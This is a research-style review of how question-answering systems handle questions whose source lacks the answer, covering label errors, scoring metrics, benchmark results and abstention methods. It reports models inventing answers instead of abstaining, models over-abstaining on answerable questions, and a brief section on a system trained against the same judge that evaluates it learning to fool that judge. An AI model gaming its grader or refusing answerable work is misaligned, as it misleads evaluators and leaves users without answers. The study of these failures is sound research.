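| Model | Measured FAR | True FAR if it answers mislabelled questions as often as other answerable ones | True FAR if it answers half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
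| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.7% | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.0% | 21.4% | 24.2% |

The ranking doesn't change, but in the middle column the better model's rate falls by almost half and the other's by less than a fifth. Wrong labels therefore matter most for the best systems. The last column is probably closer to the truth, since mislabelled questions tend to be difficult. In Asai and Choi's analysis, the full system for Natural Questions answered 17 of the 35 questions with missed answers. Removing those 35 questions lowers its false-answer rate on the sample from about 19% to 16%.

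Nobody has measured the share of wrong labels in RadQA. Sinha and McDonald acknowledge that the labels are imperfect and that no radiologist has reviewed the false answers. SQuAD 2.0 has a figure, but it comes from only 100 questions, so the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 14%. At 14%, a perfect system would have a higher measured rate of false answers than Claude Sonnet 4.5 does.

Errors in the other direction inflate the over-abstention rate. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, annotators reviewed questions that had a yes or no answer in two datasets and marked 9% in one and 13% in the other as unanswerable. If those annotators were right, a perfect system would appear to over-abstain at those rates.

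### Improving the labels

Having several annotators helps most with random oversights. But a majority vote isn't ideal, because one person who has found the answer is better evidence than three who haven't. To measure human performance on SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and broke ties in favour of answering. A dataset's builders could go further and have someone check every proposed span, even if only one annotator marked it.

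Adjudication, in which annotators discuss their disagreements and settle on a label, does not always make them agree more on later examples. Asai and Choi agreed on the reason for the label in about 70% of their first 100 examples before discussing them, and in over 90% of new examples afterwards. RadQA's physicians met after every ten reports at first and then after every hundred, but the overlap between their answers rose only from an F1 of 68.0 in the first 100 reports to 69.5 in the rest. Discussion may help less when each case requires a fresh medical judgement. It still corrects individual labels and can recover answers that a search missed, as Lehman and colleagues did for 36% of the DiSCQ questions they rechecked.

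Some disagreements arise because neither label fits. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) gives the example of a user who asks who is allowed to use an app. Most of the experts declined to answer from the policy, but others marked a sentence stating that children under 13 may not use it. A "partly answerable" label would accommodate both views. In *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2024), four programming experts used such a label and discussed any example on which they weren't unanimous. About 24% of the examples ended up as partly answerable. Two other experts then labelled the data independently, and agreement among the three sets of labels was good, with a kappa of 0.74. The label would suit many clinical questions, such as the DiSCQ question that asks for both the date of a diagnosis and any treatment. Its drawback is that annotators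 then have to distinguish partial answers from full ones, which was the harder judgement in *Do we need to answer that question?*

Language models can help find doubtful labels. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave benchmark questions to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In SQuAD 2.0 they found unanswerable questions that were ambiguous or made no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Lavi and colleagues checked 100 of their own method's errors and blamed the label for 26, including 11 of the 25 Natural Questions examples in the sample that were labelled unanswerable. A sample of errors contains a higher proportion of bad labels than the dataset as a whole.

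This approach can't find a wrong label that every model agrees with, and models are unreliable at detecting missing information. Fox and colleagues asked models to compare notes with transcripts of the consultations. The models usually scored a note lower when it contained an added or altered fact, but did little better than chance when a fact was missing. Listing the facts and checking each one against the note worked better, but even the best method detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

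The easiest improvement is to state what the annotators searched and what they counted as an answer. *Variation in prehospital ACS care within a single city*, a study of emergency care for heart patients, set such rules before collecting data. It counted an ECG only if the record mentioned one. When no pain score was recorded, it left the case out of its analysis of pain treatment rather than assume the patient had no pain. A clinical question-answering dataset could specify which documents, sections and tables the annotators read, and whether an omission counts as a "no". For the allergy question, "not in the clinical notes; drug chart not searched" would be more useful than "unanswerable" because it shows a doctor where to look next.

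## How is a system scored when some questions have no answer?

The standard scoring rule comes from SQuAD 2.0. A program scores each question as follows:

- If the question is unanswerable, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0.
- If the question is answerable, abstaining scores 0, and an answer scores its token F1 against the reference answer.

If a question has several reference answers, the program uses the closest match. The system's overall score, which papers usually also call F1, is the average over all questions.

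A system can score fairly well under this rule without reading anything. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that always abstaining earns 48.9 out of 100 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, because 4,332 of its 8,862 questions are unanswerable. Their best model scored only 66.3. The same kind of model scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer. If it found spans equally well on SQuAD 2.0 but never abstained, it would score about 44, which is lower than the score for always abstaining.

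### A metric that gives no credit for abstaining

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) calls the choice of whether to answer "a core part of the question answering task" and keeps the 51% of questions for which annotators marked no answer. But its metric gives no credit for abstaining. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* explains that this rule stops a system from getting a high score by calling every question unanswerable.

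The metric uses the same formula as token F1 but counts questions instead of words. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of answerable questions that it answers correctly. A question counts as answerable if more than one annotator marked an answer. A system that always abstains has a recall of 0 and therefore scores 0. Abstaining helps only by avoiding wrong answers, which lower precision. TyDi QA uses a similar metric and averages it over its languages.

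### Separating the two errors

Sinha and McDonald recommend reporting FAR (the share of unanswerable questions that a system answers) and OAR (the share of answerable questions on which it abstains) alongside F1. Both rates are closely related to the SQuAD 2.0 score. On unanswerable questions, a system scores 1 when it abstains and 0 when it answers, so its average is the share on which it abstains:

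F1 on unanswerable questions = 1 − FAR.

On answerable questions, it answers a share 1 − OAR and scores 0 on the rest. If the answers it gives have a mean token F1 of *E*, then

F1 on answerable questions = (1 − OAR) × *E*.

If a share *u* of the test is unanswerable, the overall score is

F1 = *u*(1 − FAR) + (1 − *u*)(1 − OAR)*E*.

SQuAD 2.0's official scoring program reports separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, but earlier papers on RadQA gave only overall scores. The score on answerable questions can fall because a system picks worse spans or because it abstains more often, so Sinha and McDonald also split any change in F1 into a part due to span choice and a part due to abstention.

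### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a test has 300 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and two systems both average 0.80 on the answerable questions they answer. System A answers 10 of the unanswerable questions and declines to answer 45 of the answerable ones. System B answers 30 of the unanswerable questions and declines to answer 20 of the answerable ones.

System A earns 90 points for its correct abstentions and 255 × 0.80 = 204 for its answers to answerable questions. System B earns 70 and 280 × 0.80 = 224. Each system totals 294 points out of 400, a score of 0.735.

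A clinician would see more unsupported answers from system B than from system A. Of A's 265 answers, 10 (3.8%) are unsupported by the source, compared with 30 of B's 310 (9.7%). These figures leave out answers with the wrong span, which are a separate problem.

The share of unsupported answers also depends on what people ask. Suppose a hospital adopts one of these systems, and 60% of its clinicians' questions have no answer in the notes. If FAR and OAR stay the same, then out of 1,000 questions A gives 60 false answers and 340 other answers, so 15% of its answers are unsupported. B gives 180 false answers and about 373 other answers, so about 33% are unsupported. A's share has roughly quadrupled, but its F1 would rise to 0.812 because abstaining earns full marks on more of the questions.

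To choose between the systems, the hospital has to decide how bad each error is. If a false answer is as bad as *c* over-abstentions, A's errors on the original test are equivalent to 10*c* + 45 over-abstentions and B's to 30*c* + 20. A is preferable when 20*c* is more than 25, which means when a false answer is more than 1.25 times as bad as an over-abstention.

The two scores are equal because of the same number. Under the SQuAD 2.0 rule, a false answer loses 1 point, while an over-abstention loses the 0.80 that an answer would have earned on average. A false answer therefore counts 1/0.80 = 1.25 times as much. If the systems averaged only 0.50 on the questions they answered, it would count twice as much. This weighting depends on how well a system finds spans, not on how an error affects a patient.

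The break-even point also changes with the mix of questions. When 60% are unanswerable, A is preferable if a false answer is weighted more than about 0.28 times as heavily as an over-abstention, because B then has many more chances to give a false answer.

Other metrics give different rankings. The table includes the Natural Questions metric, with the 0.80 treated as the share of answers that are right. It also includes an F1 score for abstentions, which AbstentionBench uses. Its precision is the share of abstentions that were correct, and its recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstained, or 1 − FAR.

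| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| FAR | 10% | 30% |
| OAR | 15% | 6.7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 score | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| Natural Questions metric | 0.722 | 0.734 |
| F1 for abstentions | 0.766 | 0.737 |
| Unsupported answers, 25% of questions unanswerable | 3.8% | 9.7% |
| Unsupported answers, 60% of questions unanswerable | 15% | 33% |

Real models can be just as hard to tell apart by F1. Sinha and McDonald found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.717 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.710 on RadQA's test set. The models' error rates imply that Sonnet gave 18 false answers and over-abstained 59 times, while Maverick gave 35 false answers and over-abstained 28 times. Counting only these errors, Sonnet is the better choice if a false answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as an over-abstention.

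How much harm a false answer does depends on how the system is used. Sinha and McDonald contrast a system that fills in a form for someone to check later with one that answers a clinician's question about a particular patient. A false answer is presumably less harmful in the first case, because the checker may catch it.

### Thresholds and risk-coverage curves

A and B could be the same system at different settings. Many systems calculate a confidence score for each answer and abstain if the score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold usually reduces false answers and increases over-abstentions, so one FAR and one OAR per system can't show whether one system is better than another or only more cautious.

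Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each model its highest F1 on the development set. This tunes a model to the weighting built into F1, which may not suit a hospital. To find a better threshold, let *p* be the probability that the source answers the question. Ignoring wrong spans, answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c* and abstaining has an expected cost of *p*. The system should therefore answer when

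*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a false answer is penalized 1.25 times as heavily as an over-abstention, the threshold for answering is 56%. If it is penalized nine times as heavily, the threshold is 90%. Both thresholds are correct only if the system's probabilities are accurate.

Researchers can also compare systems at every confidence threshold. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) uses the risk-coverage curve, a standard tool for systems that may abstain. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For example, suppose a system has answers to five questions, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the third and fifth are wrong. Its risk is zero if it gives only the two most confident answers, for 40% coverage, and rises to 40% if it gives all five.

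| Threshold | Answers given | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.55 | 4 | 80% | 25% |
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 40% |

The curve plots risk against coverage, and a smaller area under it is better. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all five would leave it unchanged. However, a system that treated the halved values as probabilities would abstain far too often.

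Kamath and colleagues trained a BERT model on SQuAD and tested it on five mixtures, each half SQuAD questions and half questions from a different dataset. Every question had an answer. When they used the probability of the model's top answer as its confidence, the model could answer 48% of questions with 80% of its answers correct. They then trained a separate program to predict whether the model was right, using the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. This raised the share it could answer at the same accuracy to 56%. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would have raised it to 75%.

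The model's own probabilities did worse because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. At a probability of 0.6, about 80% of answers to SQuAD questions were right, but only about 45% of answers to the others.

Detecting that a model may be wrong is different from detecting that the source has no answer. Kamath and colleagues tested two measures of confidence, the model's own probability and the separate program's estimate, on 4,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, choosing the best threshold for each. The model's probability scored 53.1 and the separate program 54.0, while always abstaining scored 48.9. The model had been trained only on answerable questions, so a high probability could just mean that the other spans in the passage were worse.

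A risk-coverage curve is also awkward for a test with unanswerable questions. It counts a wrong span and a false answer as the same error. Correct abstentions also lower coverage, so a perfect system would reach only 75% coverage on the test for A and B. Plotting FAR against OAR at each threshold would separate the two errors.

### Does right-or-wrong grading reward guessing?

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is a major reason models keep inventing facts, because a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses will therefore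 rank higher. Developers want high scores on these tests, so they end up with models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a reasonable answer with some invented facts. They conclude that adding special tests for invented answers will do little while the main tests reward guessing.

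"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the main tests so that their instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when confidence is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its own formula) and 9 points for 90%. Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind, and so does EHRSQL, a benchmark of questions about patient databases.

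*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers in its instructions to models. At the highest penalty, a guess is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The paper's tests include medical exam questions.

Datasets that guarantee an answer reward guessing, because abstaining can never earn a point. SQuAD 2.0 does so only in part. A model gets full marks for abstaining when the source has no answer, but it should still guess if it is sure the answer is there and can't find it. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving models a source to search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever a search fails to turn up a confident answer.

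The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the claim that these tests shape how models behave needs evidence. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) agrees with Kalai and colleagues and distinguishes two ways the tests could affect behavior. Developers may use benchmark scores to choose which model to release, or they may train a model on a benchmark's questions and reward it for each right answer. The second would influence behavior much more directly. The paper also notes that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average. In free text, a guess is unlikely to score unless the model has some idea of the answer.

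Experiments with training rewards support the idea that incentives matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. These results concern training rewards, and published rankings may have a weaker effect.

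*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that better grading cannot solve the problem because a language model cannot detect when its answer lacks support. On this view, a model can learn to produce "I don't know" as a pattern of words in certain contexts, but it cannot determine when abstaining is appropriate. This claim seems too strong for questions that come with a source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 87% of the answerable RadQA questions and only 12% of the unanswerable ones, so it must have had some way of telling them apart. The objection is more plausible when a model answers from memory, with no text to check.

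Choosing the penalty is a more practical difficulty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it should ideally reflect the harm an error would do, but that this harm varies too much between uses for a general test to capture. Their scheme also penalises all wrong answers equally, so a model would lose no more points for a tenfold error in a dose than for a wrong admission date.

### Detecting abstentions in free text

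All these scores require knowing whether the system abstained, which is hard to tell when a chatbot hedges, asks a question back or corrects a false premise. Some researchers measured how similar a reply was to stock phrases of uncertainty, but Kirichenko and colleagues found this too crude for the range of cases in AbstentionBench. They instead had a second language model read the question and the reply and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the reply was an abstention.

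The judge's instructions define abstention broadly enough to include a request for clarification, an answer with enough caveats, or a correction of a false premise. If a clinician asks which side the pneumothorax is on and the system replies that there isn't one, the reply counts as an abstention even though it is informative and may be right.

To check the judge, Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies from two models by hand, discussing any they disagreed on. They used half to improve the judge's instructions and the other half to test three candidate judges.

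| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Here, precision is the share of replies the judge marked as abstentions that really were abstentions, and recall is the share of real abstentions that the judge recognised. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the smallest model because it had the highest recall and was the cheapest to run. With only 150 test replies, the differences in accuracy are too small to be meaningful.

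These errors can distort FAR considerably, because each abstention that the judge misses on an unanswerable question counts as a false answer. The figures in the table imply that the small judge also mistakes about 9% of real answers for abstentions, and GPT-4o about 2%. If those rates held for every system, the judges would report the following:

| True rate | Reported by Llama 3.1 8B | Reported by GPT-4o |
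|---|---|---|
| FAR of 10% | 24% | 30% |
| FAR of 50% | 54% | 60% |
| OAR of 10% | 16% | 10% |

GPT-4o is slightly more accurate overall and measures OAR well, but it overestimates FAR more than the small judge does. Both judges make good systems look worse than they are and shrink the gap between good and bad ones. Both may make fewer errors in practice, because Kirichenko and colleagues selected the replies to include both kinds of mistake that an early version of the judge appeared to make. A plain reply such as "The report does not mention the ribs" should be easier to classify.

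The judge also receives the answerability label, with a warning that it may be wrong. A judge that relied on this label would tend to record an abstention wherever one was appropriate, even when the system had answered, which would make systems look better than they are.

Papers that reuse a judge don't always report its accuracy correctly. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the AbstentionBench judge's accuracy as 82.3%, although Kirichenko and colleagues report 88%. The paper also uses the same small Llama model to award points during training and to judge the results. A system trained this way could learn to produce replies that the judge misclassifies, and the test would count them as improvements.

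Sinha and McDonald didn't need a judge because they had each model fill in a form with its spans and a true-or-false field for whether the question was answerable. The scoring program reads that field, so a model that marks an unanswerable question as answerable has given a false answer even if it gives no span. This makes FAR and OAR easy to calculate, but models may behave differently when they reply to a clinician in ordinary sentences instead of filling in a form.

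## What do language models do when the answer is missing?

The broadest test of whether language models decline unanswerable questions is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues built in 2025 from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Of the 20 models they tested, Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, declining 71% of the questions it should have declined.

The questions fall into six scenarios.

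| Scenario | Why the model should abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | What is the audience score of a television series' latest season? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a point of view | A moral dilemma with no agreed solution |
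| Underspecified context | The text lacks a necessary detail | A maths problem without its figures |
| Underspecified intent | The question is unclear | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? |

Underspecified context is the scenario closest to a source that lacks the answer. It includes SQuAD 2.0 and a set of questions about computer science papers. The models did well on questions that nobody can answer but struggled in the other scenarios.

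Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions, the 70-billion version on 64% and the 405-billion version on 68%. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models their developers had started from, and found that training a model to reason at length before replying made it worse at abstaining.

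| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstains on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 (Qwen 2.5 with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |

The paper describes this as an average drop of 24%, meaning 24 percentage points, or about a third of the models' original correct abstentions. The set-up may exaggerate the loss for s1.1, because the researchers inserted "Final Answer:" after its reasoning, which prompts the model to answer. Reasoning training need not reduce abstention this much. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from the same company.

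The worst results were on MediQ, a medical dataset, where the share of correct abstentions was near zero. Kirichenko and colleagues made a copy of each multiple-choice question without any information about the patient, and the models nearly always picked an option. The format can't fully explain this, because o1 abstained on 78% of multiple-choice science questions after the researchers removed their context. Perhaps models guess on medical exam questions even without patient information because some diagnoses and treatments are much more common than others. Removing the whole case is also an extreme test, so it gives little evidence of how models would handle a discharge summary that is missing only one dose.

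### Newer models

Developers have since reported better results on their own tests. Anthropic tests its models for "input hallucinations", in which a model invents the contents of a missing input or claims to have a tool it lacks. On prompts that refer to missing context, Claude Mythos Preview responded honestly 93.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 91.8%. These figures are far above the AbstentionBench averages, but it is easier to notice that a whole document is missing than that a document lacks one sentence.

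Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports significantly fewer input hallucinations than in earlier models. This finding is based on about 4,100 simulated investigations judged by another Claude model. On factual questions without a source, however, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A model can therefore become more faithful to its source material and also more likely to answer from memory.

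OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gives a model a task that would normally require a search, but no working search tool. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra failed to mention that it had no working search tool one-tenth as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This ratio doesn't show how common the failure was.

Models seem to be improving more slowly at rejecting false premises. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview rejected them 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

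Independent results are also mixed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether models working as agents refrain from acting when they should. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 59.4 and 77.6 out of 100 on the paper's two measures, well above GPT-4o's 33.0 and 40.9. But GPT-5.4 averaged 48.7 and 64.0, slightly below the original GPT-5's 49.6 and 66.5.

### Removing the right option

A habit of abstaining can look like sensitivity to a missing answer. Matched pairs separate the two, because researchers can compare how often a model abstains with the answer available and without it. In terms of the two error rates,

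difference in abstention = (1 − FAR) − OAR.

A model that abstains at random on 70% of all questions has an FAR of 30% and an OAR of 70%. The difference between its abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions is therefore zero. For a perfect model, that difference is 100 percentage points.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, used this design in a benchmark called ArcticAbstain. They had language models write 194 multiple-choice questions from published Arctic research. Each question offered the correct answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". A second version of each question replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only right choice. Eight models answered each version three times.

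| Model | Abstains, correct option present | Abstains, correct option removed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
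| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |

Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average. The increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1 after correction for testing eight models.

Sonnet 5 abstained almost as often when the correct option was present as when it was removed, and removing it changed Sonnet 5's abstention rate slightly less than Gemini 3.8 Flash's. If Wilcox and colleagues had used only the version without a correct option, Sonnet 5 would have looked about five times as good as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

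*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) contains a more extreme case, from experiments that added the option "Cannot be determined" to questions that all had a correct answer. After further training, one small model chose this option for 86.5% of the questions in a science test, and its accuracy fell by 49 points. That model would probably have ranked near the top on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions.

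The same problem arises with real documents. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions about long documents, first alone and then as part of a sequence of agents. In one comparison, adding the agents raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 52.8% to 90.7% but lowered it on answerable ones from 66.2% to 46.2%. The agents made the system more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score for how closely abstentions matched the unanswerable questions was 0.430 for the model alone and 0.383 for the sequence.

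ArcticAbstain is a harsh test of that ability because the models never see the research papers. A model that hasn't learned an Arctic finding can't detect that the correct option is missing. Abstaining may then be sensible whether or not the correct option is there, but the benchmark counts it as an error when the option is present. Astra's results suggest that many of its abstentions were due to this lack of knowledge. The published figures imply that when the correct option was present and Astra answered, it was right about 92% of the time, compared with about 58% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol.

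Ignorance doesn't explain all of Astra's failures to abstain, though. Astra picked the right option for about 34% of all the questions. If it had abstained on every one of those once the right option was removed, its abstention rate would have risen by about 34 points, but it rose by only 11. It must often have chosen a wrong option on questions it had previously answered correctly.

Having the source seems to make a large difference. On RadQA, where models can read the report, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained about 75 points more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Those questions were not matched pairs, so their wording may have helped the model tell them apart. Still, ArcticAbstain's 5-point difference is not an estimate of how well current models notice that an answer is missing from a text they can read. Wilcox and colleagues also note that no Arctic expert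 checked its questions and that the share of faulty ones is unknown.

### Passages that fall short

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages related to the question and the model answers with those passages as part of its input. The search often returns relevant passages that don't contain the answer.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies what models do when the passages they are given lack the answer. It defines passages as sufficient if the information in them supports a plausible answer to the question, even if that information is wrong. The definition doesn't require a reference answer, so a program can judge sufficiency before anyone knows the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

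They applied this labelling to three question-answering datasets. In one, MuSiQue, it marked the passages as insufficient for 55.4% of questions, although the researchers had used only the questions that are supposed to be answerable. MuSiQue requires a reader to combine up to four facts, so some of these may be labelling errors.

All the models that Joren and colleagues tested gave wrong answers to many questions, instead of abstaining, when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer them. Supplying passages also made models abstain less. Without passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 84.1% and GPT-4o on 34.4%. With passages, the rates fell to 18.6%, 52% and 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may make a model more confident. Part of the drop is desirable, because some passages did contain the answer, so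 the wrong answers from insufficient passages are better evidence of a problem.

Models also gave correct answers to 35–62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Some were lucky guesses, since a model has an even chance of being right on a yes/no question. In other cases, the passages supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest from its training. For instance, one set of passages listed the actresses in a television series without their roles, and a model that had learned the roles in training could complete the answer. Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers.

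These replies still count as false answers. A user may not mind them for a trivia question, but the same tendency to fill gaps is much more likely to produce an error with patient records, which the model is unlikely to have memorized.

### Searching for an answer that doesn't exist

Newer systems can decide when to search and can search repeatedly. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?", and half were answerable questions of similar wording and length.

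Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. According to the paper, it also reduced how often models correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions, from 54.7% to 47.7%, though the nine models' individual scores without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%. Most of the drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, though one of them, Kimi-K2, gained half a point. For most of these models, search helped much more on answerable questions than it hurt on unanswerable ones.

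Whether models abstained depended more on what the search returned than on whether they searched. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated the question had none. Six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the evidence misleadingly supported an answer, but on 89% to 99% when all of it indicated that the question was unanswerable.

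Some of this contrast may come from the questions, since documents that expose a false premise are probably easier to find when the premise is obviously false. Xie and colleagues also added documents explaining why questions had no answer to the search collection, but this raised abstention by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the search may have ranked the new documents too low. Helpful documents of this kind are also rare, since texts seldom list what they leave out. They made up 13% to 22% of what the searches found for unanswerable questions.

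Earlier questions in a conversation also affect whether a model abstains. After a series of answerable questions, GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable one, but after a series of unanswerable questions its abstention stayed stable or improved slightly. A clinician who has had several good answers from a chart might therefore be more likely to get a false one next. Tests that put each question in a fresh conversation would miss this.

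### Why models answer anyway

One explanation is that training rewards models for answering, as in Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading. The drop after reasoning training supports this, because the models in each comparison started from the same underlying model. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. For questions with underspecified context, correct abstention dropped sharply in the first stage, when the model learned from example replies. The researchers suspect that few of these examples had missing context. A later stage, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, lowered abstention by only one or two points on average across all the datasets. The choice of training examples may therefore matter as much as the rewards.

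Some developers now train models directly to abstain. *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses "I don't know" as the target answer for questions that cannot be reliably answered, and keeps only abstentions and fully correct answers when generating further training examples. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding shorter reasoning improves abstention, which suggests that the harm from reasoning training depends on what the training rewards.

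Remembered knowledge is a good explanation for many of the correct answers models give from insufficient passages. It also fits the experiments in *SELD*, where models repeated their answers after the supporting text was removed. It can't explain the results in MediQ, because no model could have remembered the patient details that the researchers removed. It also can't explain why s1.1 sometimes made up the missing figures in a maths problem and then solved it.

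A third possibility is that models don't detect that the answer is missing. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) tested this by measuring whether a model's internal state leaned towards answering or abstaining just before it replied. The measure predicted what the model then did 97.6% of the time. It also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, so the internal state contained some information about whether the answer was missing. But the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for a small Gemma model. The result doesn't show whether they had detected that the answer was missing in those cases.

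Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final answers, which were often definite even when the reasoning was not. In those cases, the model had apparently detected a problem and answered anyway. But s1.1's developers had trained it to write "Wait" and criticise itself, so that training probably produced some of its expressions of uncertainty. When the judge assessed the reasoning as well as the answer, it also recorded more abstentions on questions that had an answer.

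Two further results suggest that a model's tendency to abstain is partly separate from its ability to detect missing information. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training on a single example can change when a reasoning model abstains, and one example is hardly enough to teach it a new skill. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shifting Llama 3.1's internal activity in one particular direction made it abstain on 98% of answerable questions, compared with 3% for a shift in a random direction.

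## How can a system be made to recognise a missing answer?

The oldest method gives an extractive system one more option to choose from, which is that the source has no answer. A model such as BERT gives every word in the source one score for starting the answer and another for ending it. A span's score, *f*(*s*), is the start score of its first word plus the end score of its last. To let the model abstain, builders put a marker in front of the text and have the model score it in the same way. This no-answer score, *f*(∅), then competes with the spans:

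*p*(*s*) = exp *f*(*s*) / [exp *f*(∅) + Σ exp *f*(*s*′)].

For an unanswerable training question, the correct choice is the no-answer marker. Adding the same amount to every span's score makes no difference when every question has an answer, but here it would raise the spans relative to the marker. Training therefore teaches the model how high to score spans, as well as which span to rank first.

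The system returns the best span only if *f*(best span) − *f*(∅) is above a threshold, usually the one with the highest F1 on the development set. For the invented X-ray report in the first section, a model might produce these scores:

| Question | Best span | Span score | No-answer score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the tip of the catheter? | "superior vena cava" | 14 | 5 | 9 |
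| Are there any rib fractures? | "No pneumothorax" | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Are there signs of pneumonia? | "New patchy opacity" | 9 | 8 | 1 |

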